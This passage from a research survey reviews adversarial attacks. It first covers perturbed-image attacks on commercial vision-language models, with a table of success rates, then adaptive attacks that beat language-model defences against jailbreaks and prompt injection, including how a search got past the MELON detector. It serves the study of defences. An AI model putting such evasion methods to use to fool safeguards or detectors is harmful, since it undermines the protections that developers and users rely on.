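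In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) identified a weakness in this method. The gradients of two successive crops were almost perpendicular even when the crops overlapped heavily, because a vision transformer's patches are fixed and a slight shift changes the contents of every one. Their M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of ten crops per step and adds momentum. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) presented IAU-FOA in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. It also matches groups of patches and varies the image's brightness and colour balance.

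The commercial model describes both the altered image and the target picture, and a second language model scores the attack by rating the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The table gives results at a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Commercial model | Image pairs | Similarity required | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | GPT-4o | 100 | 0.3 | 95% |
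| M-Attack | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 0.3 | 78% |
| M-Attack | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0.3 | 29% |
| M-Attack-V2 | GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 0.3 | 60% |
| M-Attack-V2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100 | 0.3 | 61% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 0.3 | 97% |
| IAU-FOA | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,000 | 0.5 | 61.4% |
| IAU-FOA | Claude Opus 5 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 75.6% |
| IAU-FOA | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,000 | 0.5 | 81.2% |

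Some newer models are harder to fool than older ones, and some are easier. The original M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The tests of the older and newer models used different judges, but that alone is unlikely to explain such large and opposite shifts. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which altered images and text together, found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models.

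Reasoning before answering gave models little protection. Li and colleagues fooled OpenAI's o1 on 94% of images. Zhao and colleagues fooled its successor, o3, on 98%, even though o3 sometimes detected that an image looked odd.

Attacks succeed much less often when the perturbation budget is smaller. When the budget was cut from 8/255 to 4/255, M-Attack's success rate fell from 82% to 26% on GPT-4o and from 5% to 1% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every attack Zhao and colleagues tried at 4/255 was weak on the two GPT-6 models.

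Success rates depend just as much on how success is defined. GPT-4o's descriptions contained all of the target picture's keywords only 13% of the time. The best attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded 3.3% to 15.0% of the time on models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini families when the required similarity was 0.9. The attacks usually make a model describe something related to the target, but seldom the same scene.

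Small samples can also make an attack look more effective than it is. On six commercial models, IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% over 100 image pairs but 75.0% over 1,000. Jia and colleagues had also used 100 pairs to choose its settings.

They tested six defences that process the image before it reaches the model, again using 100 pairs. JPEG compression lowered the attack's average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%. The best defence, a network trained to remove perturbations, lowered it to 58.7%. The attack was not designed to overcome these defences, so an adaptive version would probably succeed more often.

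### Testing language-model defences

Nasr and colleagues found that many designers of language-model defences had repeated the image researchers' mistakes by testing on fixed lists of known attacks, or with an existing search such as GCG that they had not adapted to the defence. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get answers that the developer has forbidden, and others to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads for its user.

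Researchers attacked 12 defences using gradients, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposes changes, and human attackers. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Two defences that emphasise the user's instructions had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but more than 95% of adaptive attacks succeeded against them. For a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The language-model search also evaded three of four detectors more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71%.

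The defence MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model still takes the same actions. The search got past MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about this check, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

As with image classifiers, then, an attacker can fool a model and its detector together, and training on a fixed set of attacks gives little protection against new ones.

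Gradient attacks work less well on text than on images. On images, PGD is reliable, takes little computation, and adjusts thousands of pixels more effectively than any person could. Gradient search on text defeated one of the 12 defences 96% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues consider it unreliable and generally recommend methods that edit the text directly. Success is also harder to measure on text than on images, where wrong labels are easy to count. The language models that grade harmful answers can be fooled, so the researchers checked every successful attack by hand.

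People also remain better than automated search at finding some attacks. In an online contest, more than 500 participants collectively solved every test in a selected set, while the search solved 69%. The comparison favours the people because a test counted as solved if any of them solved it. The result is also from October 2025, and the search relied on a language model for ideas, so better models may have narrowed the gap since then.
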